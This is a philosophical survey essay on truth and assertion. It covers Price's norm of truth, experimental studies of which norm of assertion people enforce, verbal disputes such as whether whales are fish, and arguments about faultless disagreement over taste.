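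Price took this objection as support for his view. He had already suspected that no such community could exist, and if nothing counts as assertion without the third norm, then the norm makes an enormous difference. In *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*, Price (2026) still thinks the objection supports his view.

Price's answer shows that something essential is missing from the Mo'ans' practice, but Rorty can say that the missing element is the practice of justifying claims to other people. Michael Bacon and David Macarthur have defended Rorty in this way. Macarthur points out that communal justification need not be static. Someone who meets all the community's present standards still comes under pressure to change his view when others produce better information or better methods. On this view, when the traveller tells the villager about the carter, she is simply offering him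 better information.

Knowles replies that this defence relies on a concession Rorty made in 2000. The philosopher Bjørn Ramberg had persuaded him that when people talk about particular things, such as snow or tables, they try to get them right. If Rorty's speakers already aim at getting the bridge right, they have something very like Price's third norm. Without the concession, Rorty has only his first reply, about cooperation. Knowles also notes that Bacon and Macarthur don't explain why some disagreements lead to censure while others, such as those about ice cream, don't.

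### From disapproval to the idea of a mistake

If speakers have this norm, their ancestors must have acquired it somehow. In his 2026 essay, Price discusses this question through the work of Donald Davidson, an American philosopher who thought that language and thought depend on at least two creatures reacting to the same things and to each other. Suppose that two animals usually bolt together when a leopard comes. One day only one of them bolts, and no leopard appears. Davidson said that this leaves room for the idea of a mistake, but that probably nobody could explain how creatures come to have that idea.

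Price thinks Davidson was looking for the wrong kind of explanation. We may not be able to define error in simpler terms, but we can still ask what early speakers had to do to start holding each other to a norm of truth. Price proposes that they had to praise those who agreed with them and blame those who didn't. As social creatures they already had ways of rewarding and punishing one another, so they only had to put these to a new use. Price makes a similar complaint about Bernard Williams, who told a story about the origins of truthfulness but declined to tell one about truth. Williams thought the concept of truth was the same everywhere and had no history. Price answers that it must have had one, because our ancestors once lacked the concept.

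But blaming people who differ isn't enough to give anyone the idea of a mistake. Football supporters disapprove of people who cheer for the other side, but nobody thinks cheering is true or false. A supporter who changes teams doesn't need to say his earlier cheers were incorrect, whereas if the traveller finds that the carter was lying and the bridge is still up, she will say she was wrong. So speakers who have a norm of truth must also be ready to apply it to their own earlier claims. Davidson made a related point about teaching. Even if a teacher punishes a child for every answer the teacher thinks wrong, the child may not grasp that a right answer requires more than pleasing the teacher.

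Price can reply that supporting a team isn't a belief, and that his story starts with creatures who already express something like beliefs. Michael Lynch questions that starting point in *The Price of Truth*, where he imagines the Ultra-Mo'ans, who have no norm of truth for their thoughts either. They count a thought as correct if it fits with what they have accepted before. Lynch says that they might look as if they were asking and answering questions, but they would really be engaged in elaborate wishful thinking. They would have no beliefs, because a belief is the kind of state that is correct only if it is true.

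If Lynch is right, Price can't assume that speakers already have beliefs and then explain the norm of truth as something they add later. He would need the norm to be in place before anyone could praise or blame. He could still say that early speakers added the *public* norm, by holding one another to a standard that their beliefs already had to meet.

### Does the truth schema already contain the norm?

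A deflationist can try to get the norm without adding anything to the concept of truth. Horwich combines the schema with a principle about belief that doesn't mention truth:

- It is correct to believe that p if and only if p.
- The proposition that p is true if and only if p.
- So it is correct to believe that p if and only if the proposition that p is true.

Lynch objects to the first line, which stands for an endless list of rules, such as that it is correct to believe that snow is white if and only if snow is white, and correct to believe that roses are red if and only if roses are red. Lynch asks why anyone would accept every rule on the list. A person ought to keep her promise to Tom and her promise to Bridget because people ought to keep their promises. In the same way, Lynch thinks, people accept the particular rules about snow and roses because they already accept that it is correct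 to believe what is true. If so, Horwich is wrong to derive the general rule from the particular ones.

Horwich can agree that people need the word "true" to state the general rule, since deflationists think the word is for stating generalisations. Lynch replies that we still learn something about truth from the rule. Michael Dummett had compared truth with winning. Someone who knew which positions count as a win in chess, but not that players try to reach them, would not understand what winning is.

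The Mo'ans help to show that the norm in Horwich's derivation comes from his first line and not from the schema, since they accept the schema but would reject the equivalent of that line for assertions. Price's third norm is much the same principle applied to assertion, and it doesn't use the word "true" either. A deflationist could therefore accept everything Price says about how people argue, and add only that he has described assertion and not truth. Dummett's comparison makes this reply less attractive but doesn't refute it.

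### Truth and a speaker's authority

Lionel Shapiro agrees with Price that deflationists overlook something speakers do with the word "true", but he doesn't think speakers use it to approve or disapprove. *Truth's dialectical role* (Shapiro 2024) starts from Brandom's view that asserting something licenses others to repeat it on the speaker's authority. The traveller acknowledges the villager's authority by saying "That's true" and refuses to acknowledge it by saying "That's not true".

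It doesn't follow that the villager has done anything incorrect. Shapiro concludes that people can make and dispute factual claims without holding that a false assertion is incorrect just because it is false. In *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, Shapiro (2018) had already said that theories like Brandom's have the advantage of not having to assume any idea of a correct assertion.

This fits well with the case of the villager who crossed at dawn, since the traveller wants him to withdraw his claim but has no grounds to reproach him. Shapiro also allows that some speakers claim authority only over hearers who share a certain perspective. Someone who calls a play funny may be licensing only people with a similar sense of humour to repeat the claim, so a person with a different sense of humour can deny it without contradicting him in a way that calls for an argument. Price has to say that people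 suspend the third norm in such cases, and Knowles finds that Price doesn't explain why they suspend it in some cases and not others.

Shapiro's account is weaker at explaining why people try to resolve disagreements, which is what Price most wanted to explain. The traveller can simply refuse to rely on the villager's word and leave. If both claim authority over everyone, their claims conflict, but one of them still needs a reason to try to resolve the conflict. Concern for later travellers might be enough. Where nobody's safety is at stake, Price can say that people dislike others' disapproval, but Shapiro would have to find some other motive. So although Shapiro seems to describe better what people do when they say "That's not true", Price seems to explain better why they often keep arguing afterwards.

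### If speakers found out

Price considered whether people would stop arguing if they learned that they argue only because they have a useful habit of disapproving of one another. He called this possibility *dialogical nihilism* and did not expect it to happen. People who learn why they enjoy food and sex go on enjoying them, and he thought that people would find it just as hard to stop caring about truth. If he was wrong, he said, that would be a reason to keep his theory quiet, not a reason to think it false.

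Lightbody, in *Letting the Truth Out*, finds the comparison unconvincing. How people think about an appetite affects how strong it is. A potato chip is harder to resist for someone thinking about its crunch than for someone thinking about its shape. Two people who came to see truth as a mere norm might likewise lose their appetite for arguing about it. People also give up sex or food for the sake of something they believe to be true. Lightbody doubts that Bobby Sands, a member of the Irish Republican Army who died on hunger strike, would have gone so far for a cause whose truth he regarded as a biological need.

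These examples show that people's theories about a desire can weaken it, but not that this would happen to the norm of truth. A traveller who had read Price would still want to know about the bridge. Lightbody proposes that the third norm is *truthfulness*, which includes being honest with oneself and trying to judge accurately. The villager who crossed at dawn was truthful in this sense, and the traveller still corrects him, so truthfulness can't serve every function that Price gave to truth.

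Knowles develops a stronger version of the worry, building on work by Paul Showler. Suppose someone has begun to doubt whether there are any truths in politics, because people disagree about it so much and never settle anything. If she then learns that people argue about politics only because they naturally tend to object to contrary opinions, she might reasonably stop arguing about it. Price has allowed that people already do this with matters of taste.

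Knowles thinks this leaves Price with a dilemma. Price could explain the norm by some benefit unrelated to getting things right, such as the prestige of winning arguments. People who learned that this was the point of arguing might well lose faith in it. Or he could say that the norm is useful because it keeps people's beliefs in line with their surroundings. People could learn that without losing faith, but then arguments about bridges would serve the norm's purpose and arguments about ethics perhaps wouldn't. Price has long resisted this kind of division between the parts of language that represent the world and the parts that only seem to.

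Price could probably accept more of this division than Knowles suggests. He agrees that the function of some representations is to vary with the environment, as a barometer varies with air pressure. He denies only that this explains what truth is in general. So he could say that people first benefited from the norm in talk about things like fords and leopards, and had other reasons for extending it to ethics. Knowles would answer that people who learned this would conclude that only the first kind of talk was really aimed at finding anything out. Some might, but others might notice that arguing about ethics had changed their minds for reasons they still thought good.

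### A norm that people take themselves to be under

Price said it matters that speakers *take* there to be a norm of truth, not that one exists independently of them. Lynch thinks this can't be enough. Suppose some Ultra-Mo'ans start saying that beliefs are correct when they are true, but keep accepting whatever fits their past opinions or flatters their side. They still have no beliefs, just as people don't become honest by saying they are.

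Lynch's example works against people who endorse the norm only in words. Price was talking about people who enforce it, and for many norms, enforcement is enough for the norm to exist. There is a rule against pushing into a queue because people treat one another as bound by it, and no further fact is needed to make the rule real. Price can say the same about the norm of truth.

The two norms differ in what it takes to meet them. If everyone in a queue accepts that a woman is next, then for practical purposes she is next. If everyone in a village accepts that the ford is safe, nobody disagrees with or disapproves of anyone, but the first person to cross may still drown. The villagers accept the norm that it is incorrect to say the ford is safe if it isn't. They can put that norm in force by holding one another to it, but whether they have met it depends only on whether the ford is safe.

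Price's account therefore explains why people have a use for the idea of truth, and why they care when someone else gets things wrong. It doesn't explain what makes it true that the ford is safe, and he doesn't think there is a general theory of what makes sentences true. In *Global Expressivism and Alethic Pluralism*, he says that he explains truth in every area by what speakers do with it, even where Wright thinks more is involved.

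Lynch finds this unsatisfying. If beliefs are correct when they are true, it seems reasonable to ask what being true consists in. Lynch answers that truth is whatever property plays a certain role, which includes making beliefs correct, and that different properties may play it for different subjects. For claims about fords, the property might be representing the world accurately. For some other claims, it might be having good grounds that would survive any further information. Lynch thus answers a question that Price refuses to answer. But the traveller can find out whether the ford is safe, and blame or thank the villager accordingly, without knowing which of these properties the villager's claim must have to be true.

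## Which norm speakers enforce

Price's third norm gives people grounds to censure the villager for saying that the road was open, even though he was sincere and had crossed the bridge at dawn. Since 2013, several philosophers have run experiments to test whether people actually find fault with speakers like him.

### Four rules and a stopped clock

Most of the debate is about four rules for when someone may assert a claim: only if they believe it, only if they believe it with good reason, only if it is true, or only if they know it. The British philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed the knowledge rule in 1996. He thought this rule defines assertion, as the rules of chess define chess.

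In *Evidence and Argument*, Turri collects everyday evidence for Williamson's rule. People answer a question about litres and quarts with "Sorry, I don't know", though nobody asked about their knowledge. They challenge claims by asking "How do you know?" It also sounds inconsistent to say that the match is today but that you don't know whether it is, although both halves could be true. Turri's explanation is that anyone who asserts something presents himself as meeting the rule for asserting it. The speaker therefore presents himself as knowing that the match is today, then denies knowing it.

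Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, doubts that the question "How do you know?" shows that speakers enforce a knowledge norm. Once listeners accept that a speaker has given excellent reasons for a claim, they don't ask again how he knows. So the question may only be a request for reasons, which a rule of justified belief would explain just as well.

Kneer (2018), in *The norm of assertion*, adapted a case from Bertrand Russell that distinguishes most of the rules. June is at a station, talking on the phone to Joe, who wants to go for a run before dark and asks her the time. The platform clock shows 5:30, and she believes it. In one version the clock is working. In another it stopped weeks ago, but it happens to be 5:30. In a third it has stopped and the time is 4:18. A further version, in which June doesn't look at a clock but guesses the time correctly and believes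 her guess, distinguishes the remaining rules. The table shows whether each rule, taken alone, lets her tell Joe that it is 5:30.

| Rule | Working clock | Stopped clock, right by luck | Stopped clock, wrong | Lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Justified belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Truth | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Knowledge | Yes | No | No | No |

In the second version, June is right about the time only by luck. Most philosophers deny that she knows it, so the knowledge rule forbids the claim.

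### Maria's watches

The first experiments seemed to favour truth as the norm. In *The test of truth*, Turri (2013) had 66 Americans read about Maria, who owns too many watches to remember and keeps a very accurate inventory of them. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and her inventory lists one. Some participants read that the inventory was right, and others that this was a rare case in which it was wrong. Turri then asked whether Maria should tell her guest that she has one. Only 3 percent said she shouldn't when the inventory was right, compared with about 80 percent when it was wrong, though Maria had the same reasons in both versions.

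Participants don't seem to have worried about the consequences of a mistake. In another experiment, with 105 people, the person asking was a curious neighbour, an insurance appraiser or a federal prosecutor. In each case, between 65 and 74 percent said that Maria shouldn't make the false claim.

Turri and colleagues used a story about a beach to separate truth from knowledge. In every version, the water is safe, but health officials have declared it unsafe, and Alicia examines it. People who read that she then *knew* it was safe agreed that she should tell others at the beach that it was. People who read that she thought so, or was certain of it, disagreed. But Alicia's own examination gives her rather poor grounds for contradicting the health department. Readers may have assumed that she had better grounds if she knew, in which case the justified-belief rule predicts the same answers.

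### Asking what a speaker may say

The stopped clock is a better test, because it separates knowledge from good grounds. Kneer put the first three versions to 337 Americans. Some judged whether June "should say" that it was 5:30, and others whether saying so was "appropriate" or "permitted". When the stopped clock was right by luck, at most 38 percent thought June knew the time, but more than 90 percent accepted her saying it, whichever wording was used. When the time was really 4:18, hardly anyone thought her claim was true, yet 65 percent said she should make it, and 85 percent called it appropriate or permitted.

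Most participants did not accept an answer just because the speaker believed it. In another of Kneer's stories, a woman at an airport asks Carlos where the flight to Paris leaves from, and he says gate 24. When he had read this on the departures board, 93 percent of participants accepted his answer. When he couldn't find the flight and was going on a hunch, only 16 percent did, though 85 percent agreed that he believed what he said.

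Reuter and Brössel (2019), in *No Knowledge Required*, reused the Maria scenario. They thought two features of Turri's experiment had biased the result: the word "should", and the statement that Maria knew her records weren't perfect. They varied both in a study with 213 participants, and replaced the inventory with an electronic database. In every version the database was wrong, and Maria told her guest that she had the watch. The table gives the percentage of participants who approved.

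| | "Should" Maria tell her guest? | Was she "permitted" to? |
|---|---|---|
| Maria knows that the database isn't perfect | 18.5 | 76.9 |
| The story doesn't mention this | 62.5 | 87.8 |

They also found that participants were much more willing to permit a false statement made on good grounds than a true one made without them. In one story, Robert says that Jill is at a party because she told him she was going, but she has changed her plans. In this case, 81 percent said he was permitted to say so. In the other story, Jill told Robert she wasn't going, but he forgets this and says she is there, and she turns up after all. Only 17 percent said he was permitted to say that.

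This pattern also holds in Germany and Japan. In *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, Kneer (2021) used a story in which Bob has good reason to think that a colleague drives an American car, but she has switched to a German one. 80 percent of American, 75 percent of German and 83 percent of Japanese participants said that Bob should say she drives an American car. In the airport story, nearly everyone in all three countries accepted Carlos's answer if he had read it on the board. If he had only a hunch, 12 percent accepted it in the United States, 7 percent in Germany and 2 percent in Japan.

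### Advice or permission

The two sets of results conflict partly because "should" is ambiguous. Reuter and Brössel illustrate this with a standard psychological test, in which a person puts an object in a box and leaves the room, and someone else moves it to another box while she is away. If asked whether she should look in the first box when she comes back, we naturally answer no, because the object isn't there, though she would break no rule by looking. Likewise, Maria shouldn't say that she has the watch if she wants to tell her guest the truth.

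Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, tested this by asking people what they had meant. They repeated Turri's experiment almost word for word. In the results Graham reports, 180 of 202 participants said that Maria shouldn't claim to have the watch. Half of those 180 could then choose any number of reasons from a list, and 91 percent chose the reason that she would fail in her intention to tell the truth, while 10 percent chose the reason that she would violate the norms of conversation. The other half had to choose between two answers. Of that half, 64 percent said that she would fail in her intention without violating a rule, and 35 percent said that she would also violate a rule. So most people, though not all, were giving Maria advice. When Marsili and Wiegmann reworded the story so that most people took "should" to be about a rule, a large majority accepted the false claim.

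Turri had tried to address this worry in *The distinctive “should” of assertability* (2017). In that study, people's views on whether someone should make an assertion depended more on whether it was true than on whether it was moral, rational or polite. But we would expect the same result if they were asking themselves whether the speaker would succeed in telling the truth.

A result in Turri's first paper points the same way. In that study, 116 people chose Maria's reply from seven options. When the inventory was wrong, the most common choice was for her to say it was "probably" right, but a surprising number of people had her contradict it, though she had no reason to. Those participants were advising her based on facts she didn't have.

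Still, the word "should" can't be the whole explanation, since most of Kneer's participants said that June *should* give the wrong time. Maria's awareness that her records are imperfect can't be the explanation either. Turri's *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* (2020) tested the original story on 210 people and found that including the sentence about imperfection made no difference. About 19 percent said that Maria should make the false claim, and 93 percent said that she should make the true one.

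Reuter and Brössel made another change when they removed that sentence. Their new version says that the database was malfunctioning "unbeknownst to Maria", and Kneer's stories about the stopped clock also use "unbeknownst". That word may have led readers to judge the speaker by the evidence she had, while Turri's wording kept their attention on whether the watch was there. If so, his critics tested what people would allow a speaker to say rather than what they would advise, which is what Turri tested.

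Turri also questioned whether justified belief is a rival to truth. He asked 399 people about Maria's evidence. When they had to say whether it "does" or "does not" justify her in saying that she has the watch, 98 percent chose "does" if the watch was there and 40 percent if it wasn't. With the options "actually does" and "only seems to", the figures were 83 and 10 percent. If people count grounds as good only when they lead to the truth, a rule requiring good grounds comes close to a rule requiring truth. But the choice between "actually" and "only seems to" encourages people to judge misleading evidence more harshly. And in all three countries Kneer studied, the vast majority said that Bob's false belief was justified.

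### Excusing the speaker

Defenders of the knowledge rule can also reply that June did break the rule, but had such a good excuse that people call her statement permissible. Turri showed that people do sometimes treat an excused violation as if it broke no rule. In one of his cases, Doreen is driving at 60 miles per hour where the limit is 55, because a mechanic has upset her speedometer without anyone noticing. Even among participants who had just agreed that she was over the limit, only 49 percent said that driving at that speed was in any sense incorrect. Other participants read about Robert, who tells his dinner guests that there is an 1804 silver dollar in his library, not knowing that a thief has just taken it. Only 46 percent said that his statement was in any sense incorrect. Almost nobody thought that either Doreen or Robert should be criticised. Since Doreen certainly broke a rule,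 Turri concluded that Robert had broken one too.

Kneer and Marsili reply in *The truth about assertion and retraction* that "incorrect" can mean "false", so Turri's question about Robert may not have been about a rule. They add that usually far more than half of participants call a reasonable false claim permissible, whereas only about half say Doreen did nothing incorrect. This comparison is weak because the percentages come from different questions.

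Earlier work had found that people stop denying that someone like Doreen broke a rule once they can say that she broke it unintentionally. Marsili and Wiegmann therefore ran a more direct test, in which participants could say that a speaker had violated a norm inadvertently. Almost nobody did, and the great majority said that the speaker had violated no norm.

Losing other people's trust is a real penalty, so it gives some idea of what people enforce outside a questionnaire. Kneer and Marsili describe a 2023 study by Pozzi and Mazzarella of how confident claims affect a speaker's reputation. Speakers lost some credibility when their claims were true but unsupported, while false claims with good support did no noticeable damage.

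Kneer and Marsili conclude that truth is the *aim* of assertion, not a rule for it. A footballer who misses a penalty has failed, but hasn't broken the rules. This fits the traveller, who corrects the villager without reproaching him. It also explains why the villager can't repeat his claim after hearing the carter's report, since he would then break the rule of justified belief.

These results support Price's third norm only in a milder form. People do treat a false assertion as defective, but they don't seem to blame a speaker who had good reason to make it. The results also give Rorty some support, since the standard that people enforce most firmly is justification. However, Price's claim is about how people respond when someone sincerely denies something they believe, and none of these experiments tested that. The participants were onlookers, and the experimenters had told them the facts.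 A participant who excuses June might be less forgiving of someone who disagrees with them directly about the time.

### What small children correct

Two-year-olds already contradict statements they think are false, though they can't have learned much about excuses yet. Turri cites an experiment by Rakoczy and Tomasello (2009) that tested whether children that young distinguish mistakes in following commands from mistakes in making assertions. If a mother tells a boy to put down his cup and he doesn't, the mistake is his, but if she says he has put it down and he hasn't, the mistake is hers. Rakoczy and Tomasello assumed that children themselves consider a false assertion wrong.

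Young children also talk about knowledge often. Turri reports that in some records of their speech, "know" makes up nearly three-quarters of the verbs for states of mind, and that they challenge other people by asking "How you know dat?"

Kneer and Marsili doubt that any of this shows which rule children follow. In a 2005 study by Koenig and Harris, children gave various reasons for distrusting a speaker, such as "she said wrong things", "she didn't know the things" and "she's sneaky". Children under three have at most a limited grasp of what other people believe, and older ones still confuse a correct guess with knowledge.

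A child who can't yet understand that someone else has a false belief can't tell an honest mistake from a lie. She may therefore begin by judging only whether what a speaker says is true, and later learn to judge the speaker separately. If this speculation is right, truth is the first standard that children apply to what people say, even if adults seldom blame anyone merely for saying something false.

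### What an enforced standard can show

Experiments on which norms people enforce don't quite refute Williamson, because he was trying to say what assertion *is*. Graham points out that referees in professional basketball rarely enforce the rules against contact. Similarly, knowledge might be the official rule of assertion even if people enforce a laxer one. But a defender who argues this can no longer cite people's verdicts on Maria as evidence for the rule. Some psychologists don't appeal to an official rule. *Do Human Assertions Really Adhere Strictly to Norms?* (2024), a study of threatening information, treats the four rules as people's preferences rather than as philosophical norms.

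We learn even less from the experiments about what truth is. The experimenter decided what the facts were in each story, and participants judged the speaker in light of them. Nearly all of Kneer's participants denied that June's claim was true when the time was 4:18, but most of them still thought it appropriate. So they don't use "true" to mean whatever a speaker may properly say, which counts against equating truth with warranted assertibility. Kneer and Marsili mention other work in which a good proportion of people did call a false belief true because it was true from the believer's perspective, but this is also evidence about how people use the word.

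Robert's statement about the silver dollar was false because a thief had taken the coin. Even if participants everywhere had blamed him for what he said, their blame would not have made the statement false.

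## Whether people who use words differently can disagree

Robert and his dinner guests mean the same thing by "silver dollar", so looking around the library is enough to settle whether what he told them was false. People who use a word differently may not mean the same thing by it. If each group's usage determines what its own words mean, two groups that seem to contradict each other may both be right. They would then have nothing to argue about, and a norm of truth could not make them argue.

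### The whaler and the naturalist

Suppose that people on a northern coast call any finned animal that lives in the sea a fish, and that people on a southern coast use the word only for finned sea animals that breathe through gills. A northern whaler says "Whales are fish", and a southern naturalist answers "Whales are not fish". It sounds like a disagreement, but there is an argument that it isn't one:

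1. What a word means in a group depends on how the people in that group use it.
2. The two coasts use "fish" differently, so the word means different things on them.
3. The whaler has therefore said that whales are finned sea animals. The naturalist has denied that whales are finned sea animals with gills.
4. Both are right, so what they said is compatible.
5. People disagree only if they accept incompatible claims.
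6. So the whaler and the naturalist don't disagree.

People on the two coasts are like speakers of English and Tail-English. Kripke's appeal to a community whose members check one another's answers doesn't help, because people on each coast check only their own members and find nothing to correct.

This would matter little if it happened only with "fish", but most groups differ slightly in how they use most words. The same argument about "safe", "alive" or "just" would imply that many serious disputes are misunderstandings.

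### Letting the experts or the whale decide

Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge denied that how a speaker applies a word determines what he means by it. Putnam meant elms by "elm" although he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and Burge's patient accepted his doctor's correction about "arthritis". The whaler may be like the patient. If the naturalist shows him a whale's lungs and he says "Then I was wrong", he has treated "fish" as a word they share, and they really did disagree.

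Jackman holds that sharing a language is like sharing a project rather than having the same haircut. If so, people on the two coasts can share the word "fish" while applying it to different animals, as long as they look to one another for help in applying it correctly.

But deference ties a speaker only to the experts of his own community. Burge argued that if the patient's community had also used "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh, the patient would have been right, and would have had no beliefs about arthritis at all. If the northern coast has its own authorities, and they class whales as fish, the whaler can defer to them and still not contradict the naturalist.

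Putnam's other example, water, suggests how the two communities could mean the same thing by "fish". Before anyone knew water's chemistry, people used the word for whatever had the same nature as the liquid in their rivers and wells. If both coasts learned "fish" from herring and cod, and used it to mean animals of the same kind, then anatomy decides whether a whale is a fish. The whaler may then be wrong, whatever the northern authorities think.

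The reply works less well for fish than for water, where one chemical kind stands out, because a herring belongs to many kinds. It is a finned sea animal, like a whale, but it also has gills, which a whale lacks. Zoologists who classify strictly by descent draw a third boundary. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a herring, so a group that contains the common ancestor of lungfish and herring and all its descendants also contains cows, whales and humans. By that standard whales are fish, though not for the whaler's reason. There are many such boundaries in nature, and people have to choose one according to their interests.

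### How much agreement a disagreement needs

Donald Davidson considered an interpreter who has to work out from scratch what another person's words mean. If that person is the whaler, the interpreter can observe which sentences he accepts, and when. But the whaler accepts a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson proposed that the interpreter assume the whaler is right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards, and work out the meanings from there. An interpreter willing to suppose that the whaler was wrong about nearly everything could give his words almost any meaning.

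It follows that people can disagree about something only if they agree about much else. The naturalist can think that the whaler is wrong about whales only if he has reason to think that the whaler is talking about whales. His reason is that they share many other beliefs, including that whales are huge, live in the sea and spout. Davidson even asked whether it is clear that ancient people who thought the earth was flat had beliefs about *this* earth, if they knew nothing of its place among the planets.

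If Davidson is right, two communities can't differ about everything and still both be speaking truly, because neither could then interpret the other. This answers the most extreme form of the objection, but it helps less when the difference is over a single word. The whaler calls herring, cod and whales fish, but not gulls or cows. The naturalist could translate his word as "fish" and conclude that he is wrong about whales, or translate it as "finned sea animal" and conclude that he is right about all these animals. If interpreters should find as much agreement as they can, the naturalist should choose the second translation, and then the two no longer disagree about whales.

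In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and a friend with good eyesight admires the "yawl". Ketches and yawls are both two-masted boats, but they differ in the position of the smaller mast. We would probably conclude that the friend uses "yawl" for ketches, since it would be odd to think that he had misjudged the position of a mast in plain view.

But an interpreter can consider what else a speaker says, as well as which things he points at. Suppose the whaler also says that every fish breathes water, and that a whale comes to the surface only to look around. The naturalist then has good reason to think the whaler has a false belief about whales, since that explains more of what he says. Davidson allowed for this, because he thought a good interpretation could attribute understandable mistakes to the speaker.

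### Taking the word away

In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for such cases. Both sides stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they can't find one, they were probably arguing only about a word. Here the test gives different results for a whaler who has never seen the inside of a whale and one who cuts whales up for a living.

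| Question, without the word "fish" | Naturalist | Whaler who has only seen whales at sea | Whaler who cuts them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do whales have fins and live in the sea? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do they have lungs? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do they suckle their young? | Yes | No | Yes |

The naturalist has a real disagreement with the first whaler, whatever each means by "fish", but he agrees with the second whaler about every part of the animal.

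*Disputing Definitions*, a post on the LessWrong forum, applies the same remedy to the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Albert says it does, because the tree makes the air vibrate. Barry says it doesn't, because nobody has an auditory experience. They consult a dictionary, which lists both senses. Before the quarrel, neither would have cared which definition to use. The post suggests that each invent a word for what he means. They then agree that the tree makes an "alberzle" but not a "bargulum", and move on.

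The test works only if the parties share the rest of their vocabulary. The question about lungs doesn't help if they also use "lung" differently. They can ban that word too, but they can't ban every word, so the test depends on the background of agreement that Davidson described. The test may also fail for words that have no simpler replacements. Suppose two people disagree about whether anyone ought to hunt whales. If they can't use "ought", "should", "right" or "wrong", they may have nothing left to dispute, even though they understood each other. Chalmers thought some concepts were basic in this way, so a dispute that disappears when words are banned need not be merely verbal.

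### When the dispute is about what to call things

In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whales were fish. State law required fish oil to be inspected, and an inspector, James Maurice, had sued a merchant, Samuel Judd, for buying whale oil that hadn't been. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that a whale was no more a fish than a man was, but the jury found for Maurice.

If the judge had banned the word "fish", the two sides could have agreed that whales have lungs and produce milk, but they would still have disagreed about whether Judd had to pay. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell drew attention to disputes like this in 2013, and denied that people disagree only when they assert incompatible propositions. Someone who says "Whales are fish" may be recommending a way of using the word, and someone who says they aren't may be recommending another. Nobody can follow both recommendations,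 even if each speaker's sentence is true as he uses the word. Plunkett and Sundell called this *metalinguistic negotiation*. In an example they took from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, callers to a sports programme argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. The callers all knew what Secretariat had done, but calling him an athlete would qualify him for a list of great athletes.

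This explains why people who agree about the facts keep arguing instead of inventing new words. A word may already have a practical role, such as determining who pays a fee, and two new words can't both take over that role. The proposal fits less well with how the disputants would describe what they are doing. Mitchill thought he was reporting a fact about an animal. If someone had asked him whether whales would become fish once everybody agreed to call them that, he would surely have given the answer about the calf's tail. And a juror who later came round to his view would say "I was wrong about whales", not "I used to favour a different usage". Plunkett and Sundell can reply that people often don't know what they are doing with their words, which is plausible in the case of the callers and the horse but harder to believe of every naturalist who has classified an animal.

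Dekker, in *Truth and Agreement*, goes further and argues that some of these disputes have no proposition at stake. He compares them with stipulations such as Kripke's "The stick is a metre long". If "metre" already has its new meaning, the sentence is true by definition and declaring it true is pointless. Any old meaning is irrelevant to the new definition. Dekker concludes that the speaker is setting up the terms in which people can later say true and false things, rather than saying anything true or false. Two people still negotiating the meaning of "fish" would be in the same position.

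Dekker's main examples are disputes about matters such as taste, in which two people seem to disagree but neither seems to be mistaken. This is the opposite of the difficulty with the whale, where two people who seemed to disagree might not have been disagreeing.

### A short proof that somebody is wrong

Anna thinks sushi is delicious, and Ben thinks it isn't. Both have tried it several times, and neither is confused about what sushi is. Most people would say that they disagree and that neither has made a mistake. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, shows that they can't disagree without one of them being mistaken if we accept two seemingly harmless principles. One is the truth schema, applied to propositions: it is true that p if and only if p. The other is that it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true.

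1. Anna believes that sushi is delicious, and Ben believes that it isn't.
2. Suppose that sushi is delicious. Then what Ben believes isn't true, so Ben is mistaken.
3. Suppose instead that sushi isn't delicious. Then what Anna believes isn't true, so Anna is mistaken.
4. Either way, one of them is mistaken.

The argument doesn't depend on the details, so it seems to show that no disagreement is faultless. Denying that taste judgments can be true or false doesn't avoid this conclusion. As Kölbel points out, we can still reach it if we replace the second principle with one that doesn't mention truth: if sushi isn't delicious, it is a mistake to judge that it is.

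According to contextualism, what a speaker says about taste depends on who is speaking. On this view, Anna believes only that she likes sushi, and Ben believes only that he doesn't. Neither is wrong, but they no longer disagree, which was also the result of the argument about the two coasts and whales. Kölbel also thinks contextualism misdescribes what people believe. Suppose that on Monday a man believes that Matisse is a better painter than Picasso, and also that he himself prefers Matisse. After looking at more paintings, he decides on Wednesday that Matisse isn't better. He will say that his first belief was false but his second was true, since he did prefer Matisse on Monday. He couldn't say this if the two beliefs had been the same.

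Other philosophers have tried to keep both the disagreement and the faultlessness by changing something else.

| View | What it changes | Result for Anna and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Kölbel | It is a mistake to believe only what isn't true *from one's own perspective*. | "Sushi is delicious" is true from Anna's perspective and false from Ben's, so neither is mistaken. |
| John MacFarlane | A claim about taste is true or false only as somebody assesses it. Speakers must say what is true as they themselves assess it. | Each correctly calls the other's claim false, but neither has broken the rule for speaking. |
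| Crispin Wright in 2001 | We need not assume that sushi either is or isn't delicious. | We can't conclude that one of them is mistaken. |
| Wright in 2021 | Calling a claim false is not always a criticism. | Each calls the other's belief false and implies no fault. |

Without some restriction, Kölbel's change would let people who disagree about the number of chairs in a room each be right from their own perspective. He thinks people learn where to expect agreement as they learn to talk. A teacher corrects a child who miscounts the chairs, but lets a child call chocolate ice cream delicious even if the teacher dislikes it. But if the child calls it delicious and never wants to eat any, the teacher will think she hasn't understood the word.

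Wright's 2001 proposal relied on a non-standard logic, but even in that logic we can prove that Anna and Ben are not both free of error. Suppose that neither is mistaken. If sushi were delicious, Ben would be mistaken, so it isn't delicious. But then Anna is mistaken, which contradicts the supposition. The proof doesn't assume that sushi either is or isn't delicious. Kölbel objects that someone who accepts this result can only keep quiet about who is wrong, and can't say that Anna and Ben are blameless.

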